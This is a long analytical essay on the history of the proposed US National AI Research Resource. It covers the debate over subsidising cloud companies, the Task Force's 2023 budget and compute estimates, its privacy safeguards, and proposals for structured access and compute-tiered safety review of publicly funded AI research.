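Ho and colleagues recommended that the government pay for commercial cloud time immediately, by expanding CloudBank, and also build a pilot public facility to test whether it could match the commercial services in ease of use. The government would choose between the two approaches later.

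### The objection

On 1 October 2021, two research institutes that study the social effects of technology responded to the Task Force's request for public comments by urging it to reconsider. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) argued that the recent boom in AI owed less to scientific breakthroughs than to computing power and data that a handful of companies had gathered through their advertising businesses. These companies also sold the software and working environments used for AI research. The institutes saw no way to build a large research cloud independently of them in the short or medium term. They argued that a plan meant to loosen the companies' hold on AI would therefore pay them to extend it and make them harder to regulate.

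As evidence they quoted Etchemendy's remark about supercomputer centres and the security commission's suggestion that a partnership with industry would avoid the start-up costs of a government data centre. Meredith Whittaker, one of the signatories, put it more bluntly. She told the news site FedScoop that, unless it changed fundamentally, the resource would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech", a remark quoted in TelecomTV's *US data scientists warn AI research task force*.

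The two institutes also disagreed with the plan's supporters about the word "democratize". Supporters used it to mean that more people could use the tools. The institutes used it to mean that the public could decide whether and how anyone built AI systems. They argued that an account on Amazon's cloud gave a researcher no more say in that. They said many of the people who had documented the harms of AI worked in law, anthropology, history or community groups, and had no use for a supercomputer. They also raised concerns about the carbon emissions of large models and the lack of proven ways to share government data safely.

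They asked the Task Force to recommend against shared infrastructure, which the word "advisability" in its mandate allowed. They proposed spending the money instead on scholarships for underrepresented students and for the social study of technology, on fellowships that place such scholars in federal agencies, and on public forums where the communities most harmed by AI systems could influence how those systems are designed. They also wanted NSF to keep funding AI research institutes, but without company co-funders.

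### How well the replies work

Ho and colleagues had anticipated some of this. People from both institutes attended a workshop they held in August 2021, and in their white paper they acknowledged the worry that the cloud might strengthen large technology companies. That November, Ho, King and Wald answered it directly in an opinion article in The Hill, *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* They wrote that the companies already held power over AI and that refusing to build the cloud would only concentrate it further.

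This is a sound argument against doing nothing, because an academic without public computing can rent from Amazon or work with a company's researchers, and either way depends on the same firms. But the two institutes had proposed spending the money on other things, and the article does not compare the cloud with those.

Public ownership is the better reply to the institutes' claim that no large resource could be separate from the platform companies. That claim was too strong when they made it, because the federal government owned Summit, which was still the second-fastest supercomputer in the world in 2020. The government had to buy the hardware from private suppliers, and Ho and colleagues admitted that those markets are concentrated too. But a company that has sold a machine does not keep collecting rent on it or setting the terms of its use.

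Two parts of the white paper weaken this reply. First, public ownership came later in its plan and only as a pilot, so nearly all the money for computing in the early years would go to commercial clouds. A programme that has trained thousands of researchers on Amazon's and Google's software is hard to move to another system. The institutes were therefore right about what Stanford was proposing for the short term. Second, the governing body would eventually include people from the technology sector.

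Another possible reply is to use several providers. CloudBank already used four, and Ho and colleagues noted that the government could reconsider its suppliers every few years. This protects researchers from being tied to one company. It does little about the institutes' complaint, which was about the companies as a group, and the obvious candidates for a contract were those same few firms.

The government might use its bargaining power to keep most of the benefit, paying providers so little that they would hardly be subsidised. But this reply conflicts with the last one, because by Ho and colleagues' own reasoning the government bargains best when it buys from a single provider. It would also have needed an 88 per cent discount to match the cost of owning the hardware, compared with a major university's 10 per cent.

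Renting the equivalent of Summit around the clock for the National Research Cloud would have cost about $290 million a year, less than half a per cent of the $80 billion that five of the largest technology companies spent on research and development in 2018. A customer this small could not dictate prices, and its spending alone could do little to entrench the industry. Whittaker's "large subsidy" was large only by the standards of academic funding.

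The more serious version of the objection is that researchers who learn on a company's platform, with its tools and models, may go on working that way and choose questions that suit it. There was little evidence on this in 2021. *Open Science, Closed Models* later found a correlation between cloud credits and less use of open-weight models, which gives the critics some support. It is also a stronger argument for public machines, the second half of Stanford's plan, than for dropping infrastructure altogether, as the institutes requested.

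Ho and colleagues conceded the argument about democratic control. They wrote that the cloud would not reverse the centralisation of power in the technology industry, and that it was neither an antitrust tool nor a certification body for ethical algorithms. They thought such measures deserved separate proposals. The two sides still disagreed about whether the cloud or regulation should come first, and whether the cloud would make regulation politically harder. The institutes asserted that it would, but gave no example of a public research programme that had had that effect.

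### What the cloud was for

Supporters of the cloud had different reasons for wanting it, and those reasons changed over the two years. In March 2020 Etchemendy and Li based their case on science and America's position in the world. They wanted public-interest research and more trained people, and did not mention checking what companies did. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, supported them in a commentary, *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*. He did raise the concentration of power in a few firms, but he was concerned that start-ups would be unable to compete and that the United States would lose its lead. He pointed to Chinese and European investment as a reason to act.

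The security commission emphasized the rivalry with China most, although its list of neglected research topics included testing AI systems, assessing their risks and protecting privacy. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society particularly objected to this framing. They thought talk of a technological cold war helped the companies by letting them present antitrust action and regulation as helping China. If they were right, the argument that won the cloud its broadest support in Congress was also the most likely to weaken oversight of the industry.

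The campaign's only argument for wider access as a means of oversight was that academics could check companies. It became prominent only in the autumn of 2021, in the Stanford white paper and the article in The Hill. Ho and colleagues wrote that academics with their own computing could audit large models for bias and privacy violations. Their article gave Facebook as the example of why outsiders were needed, because the company had dismissed its own research on the harm that Instagram did to teenage girls.

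Auditors need a company's model or data as well as computing power, but none of the white paper's main recommendations would have given them access to either. The cloud's data programme covered government records, and more GPUs would not have given a university access to Facebook's internal studies. Public computing could help academics audit models that companies had released and, within their computing allowance, train comparable models of their own.

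The two sides were closer on what the cloud's users should be allowed to do. If the Task Force went ahead anyway, the institutes wanted independent reviewers with enough money and authority to assess projects and monitor them afterwards. They considered a social impact statement, much like the one Ho and colleagues proposed for larger requests, a minimum. They also pointed out that no condition on access could stop a company from taking a model that a researcher had trained on public machines for an approved purpose and using it for something else.

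## The NAIRR Task Force's plan, January 2023

In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, the NAIRR Task Force (2023) called a national research resource feasible and advisable and put its cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. Congress had left the Task Force free to advise against the resource, and the AI Now Institute and Data & Society had asked it to do so. The White House released the report on 24 January 2023, with a timetable, a management structure and a draft bill for Congress to pass.

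Fourteen people served in the Task Force's twelve seats, because both co-chairs' seats changed hands. Going by their employers, the final twelve were:

- From government, Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the White House science office, Manish Parashar of NSF, Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Frederick Streitz of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.
- From universities, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Julia Lane of New York University, Michael Norman, who ran the CloudBank pilot, and Dan Stanzione, who ran the supercomputing centre at the University of Texas.
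- From private organisations, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, Daniela Braga of the data company Defined.ai, Oren Etzioni of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Mark Dean, for whom the report gives no employer.

The members therefore had first-hand experience with both rented and owned machines, and one worked for a company that might sell the cloud time. None came from a civil rights organisation, although several such groups sent comments.

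The task force held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. Its interim report appeared in May 2022, and a Federal Register notice (2022) invited comments on it until the end of June. About two dozen arrived, compared with 84 for a request in 2021. A public listening session planned for two hours ended after about 55 minutes, when only eight people had spoken. Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings* (2022), one of the more favorable replies, noted that a large majority of the recommendations matched its own white paper very closely.

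### Goals and management

The Task Force gave the resource four goals: to spur innovation, to bring a more diverse group of people into AI, to improve the country's capacity for AI research, and to advance trustworthy AI. It wanted each goal to be measurable and suggested measures such as start-ups founded by users for innovation, and papers on ethics, tools built by researchers, and spending on training and consultations for trustworthy AI. These counts can rise without anyone finding out whether a company's model is safe. The interim report had recommended allocating resources specifically to research on trustworthiness. The final plan kept trustworthy AI as a goal, but its allocation rules reserve no share of computing time for such research.

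The machines would form a federation. They would stay with their various owners, and researchers would reach them all through one website and one account. A steering committee of senior officials from the agencies that fund AI research would set the direction and decide which resources to include. The director of the National AI Initiative Office, part of the White House science office, would chair the committee.

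The Task Force recommended, by majority vote, that NSF be the NAIRR's administrative home. NSF would house a programme office of eight to ten federal employees and fund an operating entity, a non-governmental organisation chosen by competition. The operating entity would run the website, write the rules, allocate computing time and help users. Resource providers, such as university centres, national laboratories and cloud companies, would run most of the computers and compete for federal awards to do so.

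This division of labour came from physics, where one agency looks after the core of a large facility, such as a synchrotron, and others pay for the experimental stations around it. The Task Force worried that a single agency in full control would serve its own mission and neglect researchers funded by other agencies. It also dropped the board of directors proposed in its interim report, because a board and a steering committee might give the operating entity conflicting instructions.

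The plan's weak point is its funding, because NSF would be responsible for a service whose machines it could not guarantee. NSF would receive about $65 million a year for the operating entity and outside evaluation. The other $375 million would be split among the budgets of NSF and the other participating agencies, and each would have to request its share and get it through Congress. An agency could also leave the steering committee at a review held every three years.

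### One researcher's request

Under the Task Force's plan, researchers, teachers and students at any American college or university, non-profit organisation or government agency would be eligible to use the NAIRR. Stanford's white paper had proposed keeping businesses out at first. The Task Force would let in small companies that already held federal research funding, and allow other companies only limited use, for research in the public interest. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), Russell Wald said the limit applied to the small companies too, but the Task Force had listed them among the main users.

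The lecturer would begin with what the Task Force called a startup request, for about $1,000 worth of computing time and storage, enough for a class of students for one semester. The application would be a simple form with a description of the project. Staff would check that the applicant was eligible and reply within two weeks. The allowance would last a year and could be renewed. At $1.19 an hour, the discounted Amazon price in Stanford's comparison with Summit, $1,000 would rent one V100 for about 35 days.

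If the model worked well enough to need more computing, the lecturer would submit a research request, a full proposal covering the work, its funding and an estimate of the computing it would use. Panels of other researchers would meet every three months and could accept the request, reject it, cut it or send the applicant to a more suitable machine. The operating entity would cap the size and length of these grants according to how much computing it had. Because AI work is hard to estimate in advance, users could ask for more partway through.

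A researcher with a federal grant might not have to go through one of these panels. Participating agencies would get their own credits, which they could include in ordinary research grants or give out separately. The Task Force wanted agencies to have freedom in how they did this, within a limit that the operating entity would enforce. The entity's director would also control 5 to 10 per cent of all resources for urgent needs, such as those in the early months of Covid-19.

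Finally, the lecturer could buy extra time if any was spare. People who did not qualify for free access could also buy time, and the income would pay for more capacity. The Task Force did not describe a panel for purchases.

In the peer-review track, larger requests would face stricter review. Stanford's plan also had stricter review for larger requests, but these came with an ethics impact statement, while the Task Force's came with a longer scientific proposal.

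### What $2.6 billion would pay for

| | Each year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $70 million in the first year, then $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million, then $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The government would choose a new group of at least six providers every two years and commit $750 million to that group. Each award would run for six years, so once the system was mature it would have at least 18 providers, and about a third of the machines would be replaced every two years.

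No award could exceed $200 million, of which about $90 million would buy the equipment and $110 million would run it. The Task Force based the running costs on experience at other federal computing centres, where a year's operation costs no more than 20 per cent of the purchase price. For a $90 million machine, that is at most $18 million a year, or $108 million over six years. This costing is more complete than the $192 million for Summit in Stanford's comparison, which left out most of the running costs.

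To estimate how much computing researchers needed, the Task Force started from one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021. The agency had served about 19,000 users. After allowing for demand that the agency's machines could not meet, the Task Force concluded that the agency should have spent just over $1 billion. That is about $53,000 per user over the six years, or just under $9,000 per user per year, which would rent a single V100 for about ten months at the Amazon price.

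The step from $1 billion to $2.25 billion is harder to follow, because the Task Force said it had allowed for rapid growth in AI research but published no calculation. At $53,000 each, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 users, but the mature system was supposed to support 150,000. Spread over that many users, $375 million a year is only $2,500 each.

Falling GPU prices, which the Task Force did not allow for in its estimate, probably cover this seemingly serious shortfall. At the rate of improvement that Sastry and colleagues estimate, $2,500 in 2025 would buy more computation than $9,000 did in 2018. The number of users is at least as uncertain as the price. An analysis for the Task Force found 14,619 people at American institutions with five or more AI-related publications between 2016 and 2021, and 404,858 with at least one.

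A bigger problem is the assumption that the average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as the average user of existing scientific machines. Those users had already fitted their projects to the computers they could get, which is the same difficulty that makes the CSET survey hard to interpret. A budget based on their usage is reasonable for most AI research, but it is a poor guide to what people would attempt with much larger machines, and the campaign for the resource had begun with a complaint about access to such machines.

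### Capacity and capability

The Task Force said that the finished resource should provide both capacity, the ability to serve many users at once, and capability, the ability to train the most demanding single models.

The plan called for the first machines to supply 48 to 60 million hours a year on computers with four GPUs each. That would be enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each, or to give 25,000 people 1,000 hours each and let up to 40 teams take on a problem the size of training GPT-3. The mature system would be three times as large, supporting 150,000 people, or 75,000 people and 120 such teams.

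Supplying that much time in a year would take 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs running continuously, but the GPUs the Task Force had in mind seem to have been fairly slow. Its figures imply about 2.5 million GPU-hours for each GPT-3-sized project. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so each GPU would average about 35 trillion operations per second. An A100 running at a third of its rated speed performs about three times that many. The target is therefore equivalent to roughly 21,000 to 27,000 A100s running continuously at that speed.

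Measured this way, the target is consistent with the budget. If providers spent 45 per cent of their $2.25 billion on equipment, as the award formula suggests, they would have about $1 billion. At about $25,000 for each A100, in line with the price that Khandelwal and colleagues reported, that would buy about 40,000 A100s, or fewer after paying for networks, storage and datasets. The target fits the budget much less well if the government rents. A budget of $2,500 per person for 1,000 hours on four GPUs allows about 63 cents per GPU per hour, which is about half the discounted Amazon price for a V100.

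The Task Force nevertheless let the balance between owned and commercial machines depend on who won the awards. Wald regretted this, telling Stanford HAI that the government might have to rely on cloud companies at first but should aim to use its own machines more, since Stanford had found them about seven times cheaper in continuous use. Without such an aim, the plan did little to answer the objection that the resource would subsidise the large cloud companies.

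For capability, the Task Force asked for at least one supercomputer that could train models with a trillion parameters. It hoped to have one when the service opened and was willing to use an existing machine. A trillion parameters seemed like the frontier in January 2023. GPT-3 had 175 billion, Google had announced a model with 1.6 trillion, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced one with 1.75 trillion.

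But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computing a model needs. The two larger models used only a small part of their network on each piece of input, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training a model of ordinary design takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so the amount of data matters as much as the number of parameters.

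The requirement to train a "trillion-parameter model" did not settle how powerful the supercomputer had to be, because the computation needed also depends on the amount of training text. One award could buy at most about 3,600 A100s at $25,000 each. If each ran at a third of its rated speed, the machine could train a trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3, in about two months. That training would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. However, researchers at DeepMind had found in 2022 that developers get the best results for their computing budget with about 20 tokens per parameter. For a trillion parameters, that is 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same machine more than ten years.

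### A hundred thousand chips

The independent review of computing that the UK government published in March 2023 reported a much larger figure from Anthropic. The company had recently suggested that the American public sector would need about 100,000 top-specification GPUs to be truly competitive with private laboratories. The review did not cite a document or describe how Anthropic had arrived at the number, so it is best treated as an order of magnitude. It is still useful because Anthropic was training frontier models at the time.

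The table compares it with the Task Force's plan and some real machines. The figures for OpenAI, Meta and Perlmutter are from the UK review, and the two for NAIRR are the upper limits calculated above.

| Machine or plan | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer shared by many sciences | 6,000 A100s |
| OpenAI, on Microsoft's cloud, 2020 | 10,000 GPUs |
| Meta, 2022 | 21,400 A100s |
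| The largest single NAIRR award | up to 3,600 A100s |
| All NAIRR purchases over six years, at many sites | up to 40,000 A100s |
| Anthropic's suggestion for the US public sector | about 100,000 top-specification GPUs |

At $25,000 each, 100,000 A100s would cost $2.5 billion, nearly the Task Force's whole budget. By the Task Force's own rule for running costs, operating them for six years would add $3 billion. The plan would have had to be at least twice as large and structured differently. The cap of $200 million per award and the minimum of six awards per round spread money across the country, but they also rule out a single very large machine. Frontier, which the US government opened in 2022 as the world's fastest supercomputer, cost about $600 million, according to the UK government's review. That is more than six times what one provider could spend on equipment under the plan.

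The Task Force's benchmark, GPT-3, was also dated, having come out in 2020. The timetable allowed up to 21 months between the government's launch of the programme and the opening of the service, which would therefore open in late 2024 at best. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a committee of the House of Representatives that training a frontier system had cost $1 million to $5 million in 2020, $10 million to $20 million in 2021 and 2022, and $50 million to $100 million by 2023. At $100 million each, fewer than four training runs would have used up a year of the plan's money for providers.

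The plan therefore could not have let academics train models that competed with those of the leading companies, even with full funding and no delays. Clark, though, wanted the resource to help universities "work at the same scale as industry", mainly because private companies neglect some beneficial uses of AI and because people who want to learn how to train very large systems have to take jobs in the private sector.

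He also wanted researchers to study the safety of existing large models and to host openly available ones for testing, neither of which needs 100,000 chips. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen accelerators, so a resource on the Task Force's scale could have supported much of this work. It could also have let dozens of teams run controlled training experiments on models the size of GPT-3. Those models would be several years behind the frontier, but almost no university could run such experiments in 2023.

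Studying a company's own model also takes the company's consent. GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information* had urged the Task Force to let researchers spend their allowances on models that companies keep on their own servers. The Task Force said that firms could contribute models in exchange for access to the resource, but it did not require or budget for this. Clark described why such access stays limited when companies provide it themselves. Anthropic gave some outside researchers free or cheap use of its models, but every query cost it money, its staff had to spend time helping researchers learn the system, and it had no good way to judge which projects deserved help. He hoped that a public body could choose the projects.

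Anthropic's suggestion would not have kept up with industry for long either. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic took over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by xAI, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. A publicly funded system that replaces a third of its machines every two years can stay modern, but it can match the largest private clusters only if its budget grows as fast as theirs, and the Task Force proposed a flat budget.

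### What the safeguards protected

In response to its instructions on privacy and civil liberties, the Task Force proposed two zones, each with its own security rules. NAIRR-Open, for classes and ordinary research, would require a single login and little paperwork. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected information, such as health records, on computers monitored by a specialist provider. The Task Force expected the secure zone to take longer to open because of the legal work.

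For both zones it adopted the Five Safes, a framework that statistical agencies use when they let researchers work with confidential records:

- Safe projects: someone reviews and approves each project.
- Safe people: users sign security agreements, take training and accept monitoring.
- Safe settings: the work happens on a centrally managed platform.
- Safe data: the operators protect records against theft and against attempts to identify the people in them.
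- Safe outputs: the operators check and control what leaves the system, so that nobody discloses protected information.

The framework suits its purpose, which is to stop confidential data from leaking. "Safe outputs" in this sense does not cover how a finished model might be used.

Every user would take yearly training in privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The operating entity would vet datasets and quarantine any with legal or ethical problems, but keep an archive of withdrawn ones so that researchers could study their biases. It would also publish a register of every project, listing its people, data, methods and expected results. Under the draft bill, the register would be updated at least every three months. No company published anything like it about its own training runs.

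An ethics advisory board of six to eight people would help the operating entity write criteria for judging proposals, and would handle complaints. Wald was most pleased with this part of the plan, which Stanford had proposed. He saw it as an exchange in which researchers would get computing in return for adopting good practices. But the board would only advise. It would report to the operating entity's managers, might meet as seldom as twice a year, and could not stop a project. It would have little of the independence, money or authority that the AI Now Institute and Data & Society had sought for reviewers.

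The Task Force left open how anyone would review the results of NAIRR research. Jennifer King, a Stanford privacy researcher who co-wrote the university's white paper, told Stanford HAI that the Task Force needed to explain this so that users did not build models or systems that created privacy risks. She was considering harm from the models themselves, but only harm to privacy.

Under the Task Force's plan, reviewers would look harder at the scientific merit, funding and computing needs of larger requests, but not at what the resulting models could do. The criteria for ethics review covered privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and did not depend on the amount of computing requested. A project to train a model the size of GPT-3 would face a more demanding scientific panel than the crop-disease project, but the same questions about harm. The plan was also unclear about whether projects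 with credits from a federal agency would be reviewed against the ethics criteria at all.

This was tiered access in form, but the purpose of the review was to ration a scarce resource fairly. The draft bill called for "increased scrutiny" depending on the "value or type" of the resources requested. A panel that already read every large proposal could also have been told to check for dangerous uses of AI.

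The bill went further than the main text in one respect, requiring the programme office to set requirements, review applications and audit research for "safety" and for the trustworthiness of AI systems built with the resource, as well as for privacy and civil rights. It did not define safety or tie the checks to the size of a project. Officials could have read "safety" to include models that help people make weapons, or only models that are unreliable in ordinary use. The bill let them ask about danger, but the plan included no method for doing so.

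A fair defence of this is that the plan's machines could not have trained a frontier model, so a check on the most powerful systems would have caught little. Most projects would have been classroom exercises and ordinary science, and an extra review of each would have taken time and money and put off the newcomers the resource was supposed to attract. The defence is weaker for specialised models, such as protein models, which need far less computing than a large language model, and for projects that adapt an existing model, since most of the training has already been done.

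The Task Force's rules on openness would have made any such gap more serious. The Task Force wanted software and other research products to be freely available once reasonably mature, with exceptions for small businesses and protected data. This is a sensible rule for most academic work, and it helps others check results. But the Task Force made no exception for models that could do harm, and a model cannot be withdrawn once it is public.

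## Proposals to attach safety conditions to public computing, 2020–2022

The Task Force had stricter proposals to draw on. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups asked governments to give academics computing power with safety conditions attached. Some of them later argued for overseeing AI through its hardware. The 2024 paper on compute governance by Sastry and colleagues has nineteen authors, ten of whom had contributed to an April 2020 report that recommended government funding for academic computing.

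### Computing power for checking claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that outsiders could not tell whether AI companies kept to the ethics principles they were publishing. It called on developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements specific enough for evidence to count for or against them. The report's 59 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes, and did not all endorse every part.

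One of their ten recommendations was that government funding bodies should pay for far more academic computing, because academics have no financial stake in a company's claims. They saw four uses for it:

- Academics could build open-source alternatives to commercial systems.
- They could run a copy of a commercial model on their own machines and stress-test it, which might expose faults that remote testing misses.
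- They could use AI systems to search automatically for failures and hidden biases in other AI systems.
- They could repeat a company's training run to check how much compute it had needed.

Developers had no common way of measuring compute, so Brundage and colleagues also asked at least one laboratory to account in great detail for the compute used in a single project and say whether others could do the same. With such figures, an auditor might notice that a company had far more computing power than it reported using on the audited project, and ask what the rest was doing. Cloud companies seemed a promising place to check for misuse, since each serves many customers and already has procedures for identifying them.

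Brundage and colleagues' other hardware proposal concerned secure enclaves, parts of a processor that isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Phones and ordinary servers had them, but specialised AI chips did not. The researchers hoped AI chips could one day guarantee that a model would never leave a particular chip.

In this scheme, access and oversight support each other, because exact measurement gives outsiders a number to check and public computing lets them check it. However, Brundage and colleagues conceded that checking a finished model may take much less compute than training it, and simply assumed that more compute would help. Repeating a training run also requires the company's data and code, which a public computer does not supply.

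They set no conditions on the academics either, and left the terms of use to future research. That matters most for the open-source alternatives, because a free copy of a commercial system lets outsiders examine it but also makes it available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

### Studying a model without a copy

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group based in Oxford, proposed some conditions in April 2022. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, argued that a national research resource offering only chips and data would not fit the way AI research was changing. It predicted that more and more research would start from large models that others had already trained, and that companies would increasingly refuse to let people download them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can charge for it and watch for misuse.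 Many researchers would find this convenient, because they would not need engineers to run the model.

They argued that studying an existing model costs far less than training a new one. They estimated that a paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had used at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each, and as many answers of the same length. At OpenAI's price of six cents per thousand tokens, those 400,000 tokens would cost $24. Training PaLM, a new language model from Google, had cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million, or up to $23 million in the figures that GovAI used two months later. The lowest estimate would pay for 375,000 such bias studies. A budget of $9.5 million could either train one model the size of DeepMind's Gopher or give each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States $500 to spend on queries.

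The comparison is fair for questions about how a model behaves. Answering why it behaves that way may require new training runs, which cost far more than $24.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the NAIRR run a platform for reaching models through an application programming interface (API), a connection through which one program sends requests to another and gets results back. This is a form of structured access, which lets people use or study a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. It would work roughly like this:

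1. Developers place a model on the NAIRR's platform, or keep it on their own servers and connect those to the platform.
2. Researchers get easy access to most models, and apply separately for any with a high potential for misuse.
3. They pay for their requests out of their ordinary NAIRR computing allowance, whoever hosts the model.
4. They can do more than ask questions. The platform lets them compare several models, adapt one through further training (fine-tuning), or examine its inner workings remotely while the weights stay on the server.
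5. The operators restrict certain queries and modifications, and watch for suspicious activity, such as somebody generating large amounts of political text.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that getting companies to take part would be the hard part. The NAIRR could expect anyone who trained a model on its machines to share it through the platform, and the government could require the same for some of its own high-stakes models. The government could not require this of private firms, but it could pay them, promise strong security for their intellectual property, and point out that the public would trust their claims more if outsiders had tested them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with academics, who would want to share their models anyway and could use the platform to do so without releasing copies that nobody could recall.

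### More review for more compute

In GovAI's *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) thought the Task Force had handled sensitive data well but had not sufficiently addressed the risks of the models people would build. They recommended tiered access to computing, with a stricter risk review for larger allocations. The NAIRR would have to ration computing time anyway, and they wanted it to consider responsible practice alongside scientific merit.

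The argument for using compute to decide who gets the stricter review has two steps. First, more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and the leading systems in several fields, including PaLM in language and AlphaFold in protein structure, used a lot of it. Second, a more capable model can serve more purposes, good and bad. Data matters too, but researchers have no agreed measure of its quality.

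Heim and Anderljung proposed stricter rules for areas such as health care and biometric identification, but they did not want to rely on a project's stated purpose alone. Researchers had recently shown that an AI tool for discovering drugs could design toxic molecules instead, and the abilities of large general models often surprise their developers.

Compute also has the practical advantage that operators of a public machine know the amount before the work starts, because applicants have to say how much they want.

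The end of the comment sketches what the lowest and highest tiers might involve:

| | Small allocations | The largest allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | A description of the project and a signed code of conduct | An extended review, and adherence to the AI risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then preparing |
| Checks on the work | Spot checks that the computing goes to its stated purpose | Outside audits, or red-team exercises in which testers try to make the model misbehave; possibly early access for a few dozen researchers, with rewards for finding flaws |
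| Release | No special rules | A policy on publication and use; for very capable general models, perhaps an interface with monitoring and filters |

Heim and Anderljung did not set an exact line between tiers. They suggested defining it as a fraction of the operations in the final training run of leading models, with separate lines for fields such as protein folding, where the best models need much less compute.

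GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a threshold at one per cent of that would be 3 × 10²¹. Under the Task Force's eventual plan, a typical user would get 1,000 hours on four GPUs. The plan seems to be based on about 35 trillion operations per second for each GPU, which makes the user's total roughly 5 × 10²⁰, a sixth of the threshold. A project the size of GPT-3 would use 100 times the threshold, and the plan allowed for at most 40 of those a year at first and 120 later. The strict tier would therefore have added work for a small number of well-staffed teams and almost none for a lecturer with a class. This weakens the best argument for leaving it out, that safety reviews would have slowed down newcomers.

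### More scrutineers or more developers

Public computing can allow more outsiders to find faults in companies' models and test their claims. It can also allow more developers to build dangerous models, which others could then steal or download. People who support public computing on safety grounds assume that the benefits of more scrutiny will outweigh the risks of more developers.

GovAI's proposed interface relies almost entirely on users who examine models rather than develop them. Nobody can train a dangerous model with $24 worth of queries, although fine-tuning is a limited form of development. Tiered access would allow some users to become developers and is meant to make them careful. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues also relies on outside scrutiny, but two of its four uses for public computing, building open-source alternatives and repeating training runs, would involve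 the scrutineers in developing models themselves.

Anthropic's proposal went furthest towards adding developers. The company's letter appears in *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations*, a collection of public responses to the interim report published by the White House science office (OSTP) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The letter is probably the source of the 100,000-GPU figure that the UK review attributed to Anthropic. The company put the cost at roughly $4 billion for three years. Most of the computing would go to a broad range of academics, but about 30 per cent would go to a few teams trying to build systems on industry's scale. On a 100,000-GPU cluster, that share would be 30,000 GPUs, more than Meta had in 2022.

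Anthropic's reason was again scrutiny. It argued that because companies tightly controlled access to their largest models, academics should be able to build and investigate equivalents. It wanted these projects to undergo an enhanced review that explicitly considered their effects on society. In the same letter, Anthropic cited GovAI's estimate for the bias study and noted that investigating existing models is relatively cheap.

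The strongest argument for tiered conditions is that some kinds of scrutiny take far more computing than others. Testing a model's behaviour takes so little that a small public budget can add many scrutineers and hardly any developers. Tracing that behaviour back to training can take so much that the scrutineers need as much computing as the developers they are checking. Tiers put the heaviest conditions on grants large enough to start creating developers.

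### What open-weight models changed

The forecast that strong models would be available mainly through interfaces was partly right. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep their strongest models on their own servers, but other companies have let people download models. In February 2023 Meta offered copies of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. Meta later dropped most of the restrictions. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 120 times as many as GPT-3's. The leading downloadable models now come from Chinese developers and trail the best closed models by months.

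The LLaMA leak supports GovAI's view that handing out copies of a model, even to approved applicants, gives up control. But the releases that followed made the interface less necessary. An academic with a few dozen chips can now study a strong model in full, change it freely and keep the same version for years, without a company's permission. Academics still cannot study the newest closed models this way, and those are the models about which companies make their most important claims.

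Downloadable models also undermine tiers based on how much compute a user requests. Meta used 120 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 as was used to train GPT-3, and someone adapting the model may need only a small allocation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on legal thresholds for developers, recommends counting only the main training run. It accepts that fine-tuning can significantly increase what a model can do, but considers it impractical to measure again after every adjustment. That works for a company that trains its own model, but on a public computer it would leave most of the relevant compute uncounted.

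The operators could fix this by also counting the operations used to train the downloaded model. But that would put many ordinary projects in the strictest tier, and reviewing them would achieve little because anyone can adapt the same model elsewhere.

Compute has predicted ability only roughly. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which activates about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total, yet it beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Compute can be an even worse predictor for specialised tools. The drug-discovery tool that Heim and Anderljung mentioned needed only a few hours on a small company's own server to produce its toxic designs. Their example shows why stated purposes are unreliable,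 but it also shows that compute is just as unreliable in such cases.

A threshold set at a fraction of the leading models' compute would also rise as those models grew. In 2020, a project the size of GPT-3 would have used a hundred times the compute allowed by a one per cent threshold. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, a project of that size would fall below the threshold in just under three years, even though better algorithms would by then make the resulting model more capable than GPT-3. A fixed threshold avoids this, but covers more and more routine work as chips get cheaper.

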